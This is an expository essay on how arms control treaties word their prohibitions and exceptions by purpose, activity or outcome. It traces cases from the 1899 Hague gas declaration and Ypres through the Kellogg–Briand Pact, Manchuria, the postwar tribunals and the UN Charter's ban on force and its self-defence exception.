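# Purpose-based and activity-based wording in arms control agreements and their exceptions

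## What a treaty can prohibit: a purpose, an activity or an outcome

In arms control agreements, states limit the weapons they develop, produce, hold or use. Most of these agreements state the prohibition in a sentence or two, and states that disagree about compliance argue over that wording. A drafter can prohibit acting for a certain purpose, carrying out a described activity whatever its purpose, or causing a certain outcome. The choice affects what the prohibition fails to cover and what states must do to check each other's compliance.

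An early agreement on poison gas defined the banned weapons by both type and purpose. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, a group of states promised to abstain from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This is the only prohibition in the text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The ban covered a weapon only if it was a projectile and its sole purpose was to spread such gases, so a state could avoid the ban by using a weapon that failed either test. Between October 1914 and April 1915, the German army used some weapons that failed the first test and others that failed the second.

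### Gas shells and gas cylinders, 1914–1915

According to the Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*, German gunners at Neuve Chapelle in October 1914 fired shrapnel shells that also contained an irritant of the skin and mucous membranes. They tried chemical shells again in January 1915 at Bolimów, on the Russian front. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes the chemicals as ineffective in both places.

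On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the direction of the chemist Fritz Haber released chlorine from steel cylinders instead of shells. They opened the cylinders in their own trenches and let the wind carry the gas towards the enemy. The Trench's *After 99 years, back to chlorine* (2014) puts the quantity at about 150 tonnes, from around 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front.

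Germany's official history of the war set out the legal case for the country's use of gas in a 1931 chapter, which Humphries and Maker published in English as *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007). The chapter argued that a shell combining fragments with gas was lawful because spreading gas was not its sole purpose, and that no existing convention covered releasing gas from cylinders because this involved no projectile. It added that the Declaration might have lapsed, since by its terms it stopped binding the parties once a non-party joined one of the belligerents. The chapter counted Turkey, which entered the war in November 1914, as a non-party, but conceded that this point was debatable. It also argued that France had broken the rule first, because the French army had a rifle grenade whose only function was to spread gas. The German government had already made that charge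 in June 1915 in an official press report, the *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, which reproduced French War Ministry instructions from February.

Humphries and Maker themselves call the history apologetic on this subject. Its reading of "sole" also has the odd result that an unlawful gas shell becomes lawful if it is given enough extra steel to kill people with fragments as well.

The British reply came in the House of Commons on 18 May 1915, when a member asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile (Hansard, 1915). Harold Tennant, answering for the government, admitted that the terms covered only projectiles, but said the prohibition was obviously aimed at the diffusion of the gas, whatever the means. *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), in New Zealand's Evening Post, carried a German defence that also argued from the rule's purpose but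 reached the opposite conclusion. On this account, the Hague rule was meant to stop gas shells falling on people who could not see them coming and had no chance to escape. A cloud drifting over open ground would then fall outside the rule's aim as well as its words.

The German position on cylinders is hard to fault under the Declaration alone, because a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile. Tennant did not claim that it was. The broader claim that no convention applied is much weaker, because Article 23 of the 1899 regulations on land war separately forbade poison. Vec, in *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, traces how the argument after Ypres drew on the much older rules about poisonous weapons.

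It is also doubtful that the wording led Germany to choose cylinders. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to restrain weapons, describes the omission of gas canisters as a loophole that Germany exploited. But according to the official history, the army chose cylinders because it lacked the guns and propellants to deliver enough gas by shell. Germany may have used the gap in the text only to defend that choice.

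*Evasion* means doing what a treaty was meant to stop while claiming to stay within its words, and *violation* means acting against those words, openly or in secret. The German argument about cylinders is an example of evasion, while the French grenade was alleged to be a violation. When the Allies used gas from the autumn of 1915, they called it reprisal, claiming that the enemy's conduct excused their own. The wording of the ban does not affect whether that defence succeeds.

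### Three kinds of wording

Wording is *purpose-based* when a prohibition or an exception depends on what an act or object is for. Examples are the "sole object" of a shell and the renunciation of war "as an instrument of national policy" in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Under *activity-based* wording, the prohibition or exception depends on a described act, object, place or quantity, whatever its purpose. The word "projectiles" is activity-based, as is a ban on every nuclear explosion.

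*Outcome-based* wording defines the prohibition by the result that the parties want to avoid. *Controlling Prohibited Weapons and the Illegal Use of Permitted Weapons* (Paust, 1983) gives an example from the law of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare that are "intended, or may be expected, to cause" grave, lasting and widespread harm to the environment. "Intended" covers purpose, but "may be expected" covers the result, so an army can violate the rule even if it never considered the environment. Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would also use outcome-based wording, by forbidding any system able to destroy humanity.

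Most real prohibitions mix these kinds, so it helps to take the sentence apart.

| Part of the prohibition | In the 1899 Declaration | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The parties, in a war between two or more of them | Any war that a non-party joins |
| Verb | "abstain from the use" | Making, storing and testing gas shells |
| Object (the thing acted on) | "projectiles" | Gas from cylinders |
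| Qualifier | "sole object", spreading gas | Shells that also scatter fragments |
| Exception | None | Nothing further |

Small changes to a qualifier can matter a good deal. When Britain joined the Declaration in August 1907, the English text in the FCDO's treaty record (1907) had "the object", without "sole". That version would have made the shrapnel shell harder to defend, though Tennant quoted the stricter phrase in 1915. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoided this problem by covering weapons designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so adding a second use does not take a laser outside the ban.

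A treaty can also put purpose in the exception, by forbidding a whole class of things and then exempting those that serve permitted purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. The ban then already covers the act, so in practice the acting state has to show that it qualifies for the exception, whereas if purpose is a qualifier in the ban itself, the accusing state must show that the purpose was the forbidden one. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which Paust also discusses, puts purpose in the exception for forests. Armies may not attack forests with incendiary weapons unless the trees are hiding combatants or other military objectives, or are military objectives themselves. An army that burns a forest therefore has to be able to show that one of these conditions was met.

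Some exceptions are *self-judging*, meaning that each state decides for itself whether the clause applies and nobody outside reviews the decision. These clauses usually refer to the state's own opinion. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for instance, lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The lapse clause in the Hague Declaration instead depends on a fact, whether a non-party has joined the war, so another government can disprove a false claim that it applies. Purpose-based wording need not be self-judging either. For example, anyone who opens a shell can see whether it holds gas, steel or both. An *objective test of purpose* like this one judges a claimed purpose by the design and scale of the activity and gives little weight to the state's stated intentions.

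### Catching too much and catching too little

The wording of a prohibition can cover harmless acts or miss harmful ones, and correcting the first error can cause the second. This happened with the qualifier "sole object" in the Declaration. Ordinary high explosive also gives off noxious fumes, so a ban on every projectile that releases harmful gas would have covered much of the artillery of 1899. The qualifier kept that artillery lawful, but it also permitted any gas shell with a second function. A milder word such as "main" might have prohibited those shells.

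Failing to prohibit a harmful act is a serious mistake in international law because states commonly assume they may do whatever no rule forbids. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, a study of how international law copes with new technology, illustrates this with an example adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the first automobile could have driven in a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have kept it out, but would have caused some argument about whether baby carriages were allowed.

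Purpose-based wording tends to last through technical change because it covers new devices that serve the same purpose. A ban on all weapons for spreading gas would have covered the cylinders at Ypres even if no one had foreseen them. But this wording makes *verification*, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, difficult. Many things are *dual use*, usable for both permitted and prohibited purposes. Chlorine in a steel cylinder is an ordinary industrial product, and little about it reveals a military aim until several thousand cylinders are placed in a front-line trench.

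The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for "peaceful purposes". *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972) notes that reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" is difficult because aggressive and defensive uses of a system may be hard to tell apart, and the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes about the distinction.

Activity-based wording is easier to verify than purpose-based wording, because other states can often see or count what it describes, but a new technique may fall outside the description. The same space treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. In the 1960s strategists were discussing a missile that would enter a very low orbit, about 100 miles up, and fire rockets to descend before completing a full circuit. It was unclear whether this counted as placing a weapon in orbit. Italy's representative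 at the United Nations tried to establish that such "semi-orbital" weapons were illegal, apparently without success, according to *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements*.

The general pattern has limits, and the Hague Declaration is one of the cases that fit it poorly. Its purpose wording failed first, six months before anyone released gas from cylinders at Ypres, because an easily devised shell with two functions got around it. Purpose wording lasts only if the drafter also accounts for mixed purposes. Outcome wording is broader still, since it covers every way of reaching the result, including ways nobody has imagined. But enforcement after the result has happened comes too late to prevent it. Acting earlier requires the parties to agree on a forecast, and states with money or security at stake tend to forecast differently.

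### How lawyers read the words

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the standard rules for interpreting treaties. International courts treat them as customary law and so apply them to older treaties too. Under Article 31, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Context includes the preamble, the annexes, and certain agreements and instruments that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Interpreters must also take account of later agreements on interpretation, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

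Article 32 also allows supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the drafting record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. A reader may use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Under these rules, Britain and Germany have about equally strong cases in their 1915 dispute. The ordinary meaning of "projectiles" supports Germany on the cylinders. The preamble supports Britain because it invokes the humane sentiments of the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an earlier ban on small explosive bullets. Tennant's appeal to the aim of the rule also supports Britain, but under Article 31 that aim only helps to interpret the terms, and it is difficult to see how any interpretation could make a cylinder a projectile. Britain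 has a stronger case on the shrapnel shells. A reader could argue that it is unreasonable for added fragments to make a gas shell lawful, and could consult the drafting record to see what "sole" was meant to achieve.

A treaty's "object and purpose" is the aim of the treaty as a whole, while purpose-based wording refers to the aim of the act or object being banned. Every treaty has an object and purpose, even one that bans a described activity without mentioning what the activity is for. The Declaration's wording refers to the purpose of a shell, which is to spread gas. The purpose of the Declaration itself is whatever the parties hoped to achieve by banning such shells, and in 1915 London and Berlin could describe that in ways that led to opposite results.

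### General principles or specific prohibitions

Lawyers and arms control analysts have long disagreed about whether broad principles or specific bans restrain weapons better. The dispute dates back at least to The Hague in 1899, where, according to Paust, the United States sought general prohibitions and Russia sought specific ones.

Paust prefers general principles to bans on specific weapons. The law of war already forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and he thinks enforcing those rules matters far more than writing a new treaty for each new device. He argues that technology often makes specific bans obsolete, so drafting them means regulating the weapons of the past. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and lawyer whom Paust quotes as an opponent, rejected this argument because states can revise the list as new weapons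 appear. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese wanted lists alongside a general standard that could cover at least the most blatant future cases. Paust accepts that either method can fail. Early attempts to control the crossbow and the musket failed once warfare had changed.

Scharre and Lamberth argue for clear and simple bans. States restrain themselves in war largely because they fear retaliation in kind, and this works only if both sides know what is forbidden. They find that complete bans, such as those on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and chemical weapons, have largely held, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers against some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of wording, because by their own account military value matters most, and bombers and submarines were worth more to the states that had them than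 blinding lasers are. They also note that the "complete" bans on landmines and cluster munitions still have complications in their definitions. For weapons that do not yet exist, their view is somewhat closer to Paust's. They write that drafters are unlikely to predict the technical details, so an early ban has a better chance if it focuses on what the weapon is intended to do.

The two sides disagree partly because they want a rule for different purposes. A court or critic can apply a principle against unnecessary suffering to any weapon after it has been used, but rival armies choosing ammunition before a battle need a clear limit that both recognize.

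An experiment by Canfil provides some evidence. He asked 450 legal practitioners and advanced law students to advise on whether an invented treaty restricted a new satellite. He varied the precision of the treaty's terms, the novelty of the satellite and whether the client was a neutral registry or a government that wanted the satellite allowed. Advisers given general terms converged on restrictive readings, even when the client wanted a permissive one. Canfil distinguishes *general* terms, which name a broad category, from *vague* terms, which have unclear boundaries and invite rival readings. His participants were interpreting a fictional treaty in peacetime, and a general staff short of ammunition in wartime may respond to legal advice differently.

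His distinction also shows that the choice between principles and specific bans is separate from the choice between purpose and activity. "Any nuclear explosion" describes an activity in very general terms. Purpose-based wording can be vague, as in "peaceful purposes", or precise, as in the gas clause of 1899, where the word "sole" added precision but also made the clause easy to get round.

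## The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928: renouncing war by its purpose

The Kellogg–Briand Pact used purpose to single out one kind of war, as the Hague Declaration had done for one kind of shell. Fifteen states signed the pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and it came into force the following July. Its usual name comes from the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand. Before the First World War, governments had treated going to war as a lawful choice of policy, and in 1920 the Covenant of the League of Nations restricted that choice without abolishing it. In their reappraisal, *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, Bunck and Fowler (2019) describe the pact as the first treaty in which a wide range of governments condemned war as a tool of foreign policy. *Comments Attached to the Briand-Kellogg Pact* (Takó, 2023) reports that 63 of the 67 states then in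 existence ratified it.

### What the articles leave undefined

*Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928) has only two substantive articles. In Article I the parties condemn war as a way to settle "international controversies" and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy" in their relations with each other. In Article II they agree to seek to settle all their disputes, whatever their nature or origin, only by "pacific means". Neither article mentions self-defence or any other exception. The only penalty is in the preamble, under which a signatory that resorts to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty". The pact sets up no court to apply the articles and has no clause on withdrawal or expiry.

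The treaty does not define "war". Many lawyers of the time considered war a legal condition that began when a state declared it or clearly intended it. A government that shelled a foreign port to force payment of a debt could call this a reprisal, a limited use of force short of war. Bunck and Fowler note that the pact does not settle whether it covers reprisals or other fighting that a government declines to call war.

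The pact's purpose-based wording is the phrase "instrument of national policy". It clearly covers a war to take a neighbour's province, but other cases are harder. Bunck and Fowler collect some of the questions contemporaries raised. One scholar asked whether a state could still fight for an international policy, for a religious dogma or to crush the Soviet Union. Another observer pointed out that "policy" suggests a settled rule of conduct, and asked whether a government could wage war as an exception to its rule. Hill (1928), in *The Multilateral Treaty for the Renunciation of War*, read the phrase as permitting defence against invasion. He thought it also allowed armed intervention to protect citizens abroad and national rights at sea, as long as the other side gave no redress. This second permission covers much of what the great powers had used force for in the previous century.

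Article II refers to the means of settling a dispute and not to the purpose of the war, so it is closer to activity-based wording. Hill thought this article gave the treaty its significance, because it avoided a quarrel over words such as "aggression" and "defence". The American lawyer David Hunter Miller even found in it a test for who had broken the treaty, namely whichever party had not tried for a peaceful settlement. Wright (1929), in *The Interpretation of Multilateral Treaties*, doubted that the words supported this. The article specifies how states must settle disputes but does not oblige them to reach a settlement. A government satisfied with the status quo can refuse every proposal, leaving its rival with a grievance and no lawful way to press it.

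### The exchange of notes

In 1927, Briand originally proposed a treaty between France and the United States alone. American critics said this would amount to an alliance, and in December Kellogg suggested extending it to all the principal powers. *The Kellogg Treaties Sanction War* (Borchard, 1929) describes the negotiations that followed. France responded by offering to renounce only "wars of aggression". Kellogg rejected the qualifier because he thought nobody could define aggression satisfactorily. In February 1928 he warned that reservations would impair, if not destroy, the significance of the whole effort.

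France then set out its conditions in letters and an alternative draft. It wanted an understanding that the treaty would not affect the right of self-defence, duties under the League Covenant, the Locarno treaties of 1925 on security in western Europe, or France's treaties with its own allies. It also wanted a breach by one party to release the others, and every state to sign before the treaty bound anyone. Kellogg accepted all these conditions except the last, but he stated his agreement in a speech in April and a note to the governments on 23 June rather than in the treaty.

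The copy of that note for London is *Mr. Atherton to Sir Austen Chamberlain* (Atherton, 1928). Kellogg argued that the League Covenant might authorise war in some circumstances but did not require it, so a League member could keep to both the Covenant and the pact. He reasoned that a state that went to war in violation of the Locarno treaties would also break the new pact. The other parties would then be free of their obligations towards that state under the pact and could come to the victim's aid.

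The most important statement in the correspondence was Kellogg's answer that every nation was free to defend its territory, whatever treaties it had signed, and that "it alone is competent to decide" when self-defence required war. If its case was good, he added, "the world will applaud and not condemn its action". He opposed writing the right into the treaty because an unscrupulous government could arrange events to fit an agreed definition. Two days later, the Australian Press Association reported that the English jurist Sir Frederick Pollock had asked whether Kellogg had considered that implied exceptions might turn out wider than expressed ones.

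Kellogg's sentence can mean that a state under attack decides for itself whether to fight, without asking anyone's permission. This is hard to object to, since a state cannot wait for permission while enemy troops cross its border. The sentence can also mean that the state's decision is final, so that nobody may later find that there was no attack. Only the second reading makes the exception self-judging. Kellogg's remark about the world's applause favours the first reading, because it implies that others will judge whether the state had a good case. But according to Takó, Kellogg also told the Senate that no state would have signed if a separate body were to decide the question, which gives the second reading some support.

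Britain added its own claim in a note of 19 May, and repeated it in July when it agreed to sign. It said it was raising the matter because of Article I's wording on war as an instrument of national policy. Britain described certain regions of the world as "a special and vital interest for our peace and safety", and said it would treat protecting them against attack as self-defence. The note did not name the regions, but Wright thought the government probably had in mind an invasion of somewhere like Egypt or the Hejaz, in western Arabia. In the House of Commons, the foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, called this a British Monroe Doctrine, after the American policy of keeping European powers out of Latin America.

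### Reservations or interpretations

A reservation changes what a treaty requires of the state that makes it, while an interpretation states what the treaty already means. In 1928, a reservation generally needed the consent of all the other parties. The Soviet Union, Persia, Egypt and Afghanistan objected to the British claim. Takó argues that Britain could not have become a party if its claim had been a reservation, yet everyone treated Britain as a party. She adds that the states sent their notes before signing rather than at signature or ratification, and that the United States declared its own ratification free of reservations. She concludes that the notes were interpretations and that they bind all the parties.

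The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. Kellogg's own position is unclear. According to Wright, newspapers in August 1928 reported him as saying that the notes were "in no way a part of the pact", whereas Takó says he later treated them as its official and binding interpretation. Kellogg did promise to send the full correspondence to the 48 other governments he invited to join, so they could hardly claim ignorance of it. Takó's test for a binding interpretation is that all parties agree to it. The right of self-defence easily meets this test, because every original signatory that commented on the draft asserted it. The "certain regions" claim seems to fail because four states rejected it.

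The classification also affects who can use Kellogg's sentence. A reservation mainly benefits the government that made it. If the sentence was instead an agreed interpretation, it became part of what "renounce" means for every party, and any of them could quote it in its own defence, including governments that the drafters never expected to rely on it.

### Whether the notes emptied the pact

Ten days before the signing, Borchard, a professor of law at Yale, told an audience at Williamstown that the notes had turned a renunciation of war into a solemn sanction for it. The exceptions he listed were wars of self-defence, as each party defined it, and wars under the Covenant, Locarno and the French alliances. He thought it would be hard to name a war of the past century that did not fit one of them. He found the British claim worse than the Monroe Doctrine, whose geographic limits were at least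 known. In his view the official interpretation was as much a part of the treaty as if the parties had written it into Article I. He also complained that the United States had recognised the League's right to make war, even on America, without gaining any voice in League decisions.

Fenwick (1928), in *War as an Instrument of National Policy*, conceded that the duties were vague and had numerous loopholes, but argued that they were still legal duties because the parties had put them in a formal contract. He also held that the pact changed the place of war in international law even though it added no machinery. Hill argued that some such exceptions were unavoidable, because no responsible government would have ratified a pact that required it to let itself be invaded.

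Borchard's case is strongest on the British regions, where the exception had no stated limit. On self-defence, his case depends on the second reading of Kellogg's sentence, that others may not review a state's claim afterwards. If they may, an invader cannot make a war of conquest lawful by calling it defensive, and many wars of the previous century fall outside the exception. Few governments say openly that they are fighting for territory, but one that did would be in breach on either reading.

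The general law of self-defence left another loophole. Takó points out that customary law at the time allowed a state to use force before an actual attack if the danger was immediate and overwhelming, and left no other means and no time to deliberate. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster had framed this standard after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The test is demanding only if someone other than the attacker applies it.

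### Manchuria, 1931–1933

Japan controlled the South Manchuria Railway in north-eastern China and kept about 10,000 soldiers there to protect it, according to *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary of the League of Nations' findings. On the night of 18 September 1931, an explosion damaged the line near Mukden (now Shenyang). The League of Nations (1933) reported both sides' accounts. The Japanese army said a patrol of seven men heard the blast, saw Chinese soldiers running away and came under fire when it gave chase. China said Japanese troops opened fire on its soldiers and bombarded their barracks without provocation. Historians now generally agree that officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, set the charge themselves.

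By morning the Japanese army held Mukden, and by the following February it controlled most of Manchuria's cities. In March 1932 a nominally independent state called Manchukuo came into being under Japanese protection. Neither Japan nor China had declared war. Japan called the affair an incident, and its delegate told the League that Japan had taken temporary protective measures against pressing danger, as other powers had done before.

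Avoiding the word "war" helped Japan under Article I, which on a narrow reading did not apply to an undeclared conflict. The historian Thomas Bailey, whom Bunck and Fowler quote, later wrote that the pact had outlawed only "the declarations of wars". Article II was harder for Japan to get around because it required disputes to be settled by pacific means, and capturing a city is not pacific. Japan therefore also needed to claim self-defence, since troops repelling an attack are not trying to settle a dispute by force.

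The United States responded before any inquiry had reported. On 7 January 1932 Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, sent identical notes to China and Japan, declaring that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement that either government brought about by means contrary to the pact. The League Assembly adopted this policy, known as the Stimson doctrine of non-recognition, in a resolution that March. Applying it did not require deciding whether the fighting was a war, because force could violate Article II whatever it was called. But the doctrine withheld only legal recognition, and the Japanese army did not withdraw.

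Meanwhile the League had sent a commission under the British Earl of Lytton, with members from France, Germany, Italy and the United States. Its report, which the League distributed in October 1932, found that the damage to the railway could not have justified military action. A southbound train had still reached Mukden on time after the explosion. The Japanese had carried out a prepared plan with "swiftness and precision", while the Chinese had made no concerted or authorised attack. The commission therefore concluded that the night's operations were not legitimate self-defence, though it did not exclude the possibility that the officers on the spot had believed they were. It described relations between the two countries as "war in disguise", a phrase Time quoted in *Five Wise Westerners*.

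The commission thus applied an objective test of purpose. It judged the operation by its scale and preparation rather than by what the officers may have believed. Under a self-judging exception, the commission would have had to defer to their belief.

Japan replied that November in *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report of the Commission* (League of Nations, 1932). It quoted Kellogg's sentence on who decides whether self-defence requires war, similar statements from the British, French and German notes, and an American Senate resolution that self-protection may extend beyond a state's own territory. Japan concluded from these that only the interested state could judge an act of self-defence. It ended the Kellogg quotation just before his remark about the world applauding or condemning the state's action.

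Japan then argued that the facts met Webster's standard. It said that its commander had 10,400 men along 1,100 kilometres of railway, facing 220,000 Chinese troops, and that an attack at one point might have spread to all the others. He had no choice of means and no time to think, and any outnumbered garrison would have had a prepared plan. This part of the argument has some merit, since a force in that position might well need to move quickly. However, it is hard to reconcile with the first part, because a government that offers evidence under a standard has accepted that someone else can assess it. It also explains little about the months that followed. Japan's answer was that nobody can limit the consequences of self-defence once the other side resists, which would allow a single night's skirmish to justify seizing a territory larger than France.

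The League rejected the claim in February 1933. According to Time's *The League World v Japan*, the League's report repeated that the officers may have believed they were defending themselves, but refused to regard Japan's measures "as a whole" as self-defence. United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria* reports a further finding that a state acting in legitimate defence must still meet its obligations under the Covenant. Japan alone voted against the report in the Assembly, and the next month it announced it was leaving the League. Its case was an attempt at evasion that relied on the notes other great powers had written for themselves. On the facts the commission found, the occupation was a violation. The wording gave Japan an argument but did not prevent the League from reaching a clear finding, and Japan kept Manchuria because no government was prepared to fight for it.

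Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 had a similar result. The Italian government presented the campaign as defensive, citing a border clash the previous year. The historian E. H. Carr, quoted by Bunck and Fowler, thought this disguise thinner than Japan's. Within days, the League found that Italy had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant. Its members imposed economic sanctions that excluded oil, then lifted them after Italy annexed Ethiopia in 1936. Britain and France recognised the conquest in 1938, so non-recognition failed there for a time as well.

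### The reading at Nuremberg and Tokyo

After the Second World War, the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg and Japanese leaders in Tokyo, partly for planning and waging aggressive war. The pact was an important part of the legal basis for these charges. The Nuremberg tribunal reasoned in 1946 that renouncing war as an instrument of national policy must make such war illegal, and that such war "certainly includes a war of aggression". It then held that those who plan and wage an illegal war commit a crime.

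The defence objected that the pact does not call war a crime or provide a court to try anyone. The tribunal answered that the same was true of the Hague Convention of 1907, which had forbidden ill-treatment of prisoners without setting penalties, yet courts had long punished people for it. The comparison is not very close, because armies had been trying enemy soldiers for war crimes since before 1907, while nobody had ever convicted a minister for starting a war. The pact's text supports the finding that aggressive war was illegal for states much better than it supports the finding that it was a crime for individuals.

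Germany's lawyers also used Kellogg's sentence to defend the invasion of Norway in April 1940. They argued that the invasion had forestalled an Allied landing and that, under the notes of 1928, Germany alone could decide whether it was necessary. The tribunal held that Germany's decision was not conclusive, because international law could be enforced only if someone could investigate whether a supposedly defensive act was really aggressive. It then applied Webster's standard and found from captured German planning documents that Germany had not invaded to prevent an imminent landing.

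In 1948 the Tokyo tribunal reached the same conclusion about Japan. It held that a state may initially decide that it must defend itself, but does not have the final word on whether it was justified, because giving it the final word would nullify the pact. This is the first reading of Kellogg's sentence. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, dissented. He read the notes literally and held that if each state judged its own self-defence, the pact had not made any war illegal.

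The drafting history largely supports Pal's reading, since in 1928 the governments showed no wish for outside review. The majority's reading has the advantage of leaving the treaty with some effect, as a good-faith reading normally should. It was also convenient for the states that supplied the judges. The American, British and French governments had told their partners in 1928 that each state alone would decide whether it was acting in self-defence, and their judges now denied that argument to the leaders of defeated enemies.

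### The claim that the pact ended conquest

*The Internationalists* (2017), by the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, is the most ambitious defence of the pact. They agree that its immediate effect was destructive, because it took away the main means by which states had enforced their rights and its drafters "failed to replace it with a new system" (quoted in Bunck and Fowler). But they argue that it also took away the legal basis of conquest. While war was lawful, a state gained good title to territory it won by war, but that title had no foundation once war was unlawful. Stimson's refusal to recognise Manchukuo followed from this change.

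They tested this with a political science dataset of territorial changes since 1816. From 1816 to 1928 they counted roughly one conquest every ten months, which transferred an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year. After 1948 the rate fell to about one every four years, and the area to about 15,000 square kilometres a year. An average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

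In the twenty years between those two periods, Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union took an enormous amount of territory, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that most of these conquests did not last. The victors of 1945 generally returned land to whoever had held it before the pact, and the main exceptions were Soviet gains. This is significant because earlier victors had usually kept what they took, but it does not show that the pact was the reason for the change. The Allies could return Manchuria to China because they had defeated Japan, and they had other motives for undoing their enemies' gains.

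Several other things changed at about the same time. The UN Charter banned the use of force in 1945. Nuclear weapons made war between the strongest states far more dangerous, and the United States, by then the most powerful of them, generally preferred existing borders. Many conquests before 1928 were colonial, and decolonisation removed that source. Comparing averages before and after the pact cannot separate these influences. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal also finds a norm against conquest after 1945, but gives much of the credit to American support for it. The pact may still have mattered as the source of the rule that a powerful state later chose to enforce.

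States have also changed what they try to take, which the fall in the numbers doesn't show. Dan Altman, another political scientist, found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had almost disappeared while attempts to seize small areas continued. Attackers now tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where they can take the land quickly and expect the other side to give it up rather than start a war.

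## The UN Charter: a ban on force and its self-defence exception

The Kellogg–Briand Pact left "war" undefined and did not mention self-defence in its articles. The governments that drafted the United Nations Charter at San Francisco in 1945 used different wording on both points. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" rather than from war, and Article 51 makes self-defence an explicit exception, with conditions.

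The new wording closed the gap that Japan had tried to use in Manchuria. A government that shells a city is using force even if it calls the operation an incident or a reprisal. The word "threat" extends the ban to an ultimatum that never leads to fighting. The wording up to this point is activity-based.

But the sentence goes on to refer to force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state ...". If these words limit the ban, some force falls outside it. Commandos who rescue hostages and leave take no territory and overthrow no government. A state that invades to stop a massacre could even claim to be serving the UN's purposes, since Article 1 includes respect for human rights. On this reading, the legality of force once more depends on its purpose.

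The drafting record gives this reading little support. Smaller states had asked for the words on territory and independence as an extra assurance, and the American delegate told the conference that the phrase "in any other manner" was meant to prevent loopholes. Article 1 also gives little help to a state acting alone, because its means for keeping the peace are collective measures and peaceful settlement. Still, the drafters did not end the ban at the word "force", and lawyers have based arguments on the additional words ever since.

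### Minesweeping in the Corfu Channel, 1946

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, heard an argument based on purpose in its first case. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired towards British warships in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. On 22 October Britain sent four warships through the channel, and two struck mines, with serious loss of life. Albania refused to let Britain sweep Albanian territorial waters for mines. The Royal Navy swept them anyway on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and other warships standing by.

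Britain said it had swept the mines to secure them as evidence for an international tribunal before anyone removed them. Its counsel, Sir Eric Beckett, also argued from the wording of Article 2(4) that the sweep had not deprived Albania of territory or political independence. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (ICJ, 1949), the judges rejected the claimed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force". They observed that only the most powerful states would be able to use such a right. They also rejected Britain's argument that the sweep was lawful self-help. They held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but counted Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance.

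The judges rested their decision on sovereignty and did not interpret Article 2(4) or answer Beckett's point about its wording. Defenders of the narrower ban can therefore say that the court rejected one particular claim and left the meaning of the wording open. However, other purposes would probably not fare much better, since the navy was collecting evidence for a court and its ships left the next day. Belgium nevertheless used a similar argument in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the argument.

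Britain's purpose did help its case over the October voyage. Albania said the voyage was a political mission, not innocent passage. The judges looked at how the ships had behaved and, because the crews were at action stations, inferred that Britain had meant both to test Albania's attitude and to deter further firing. They accepted these aims because Britain was affirming a right of passage that Albania had unjustly denied. The vote on this point was 14 to 2, according to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (ICJ, 1949), whereas the ruling against the minesweeping was unanimous. A legitimate purpose could support Britain's use of a right it already had, but could not create a right to enter Albanian waters and sweep for mines.

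### The parts of Article 51

Under Article 51, nothing in the Charter impairs "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack.

The word "inherent" implies that the right existed before the Charter. Lawyers who favour a broad right conclude that states kept whatever customary law allowed them in 1945, including some right to strike first. Their opponents answer that the drafters would then have had no reason to add "if an armed attack occurs". "Armed attack" is also narrower than "use of force", so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. Whether an attack occurred is a question of fact that others can examine, whereas Kellogg's note of 1928 made each state the only competent judge of its own defence.

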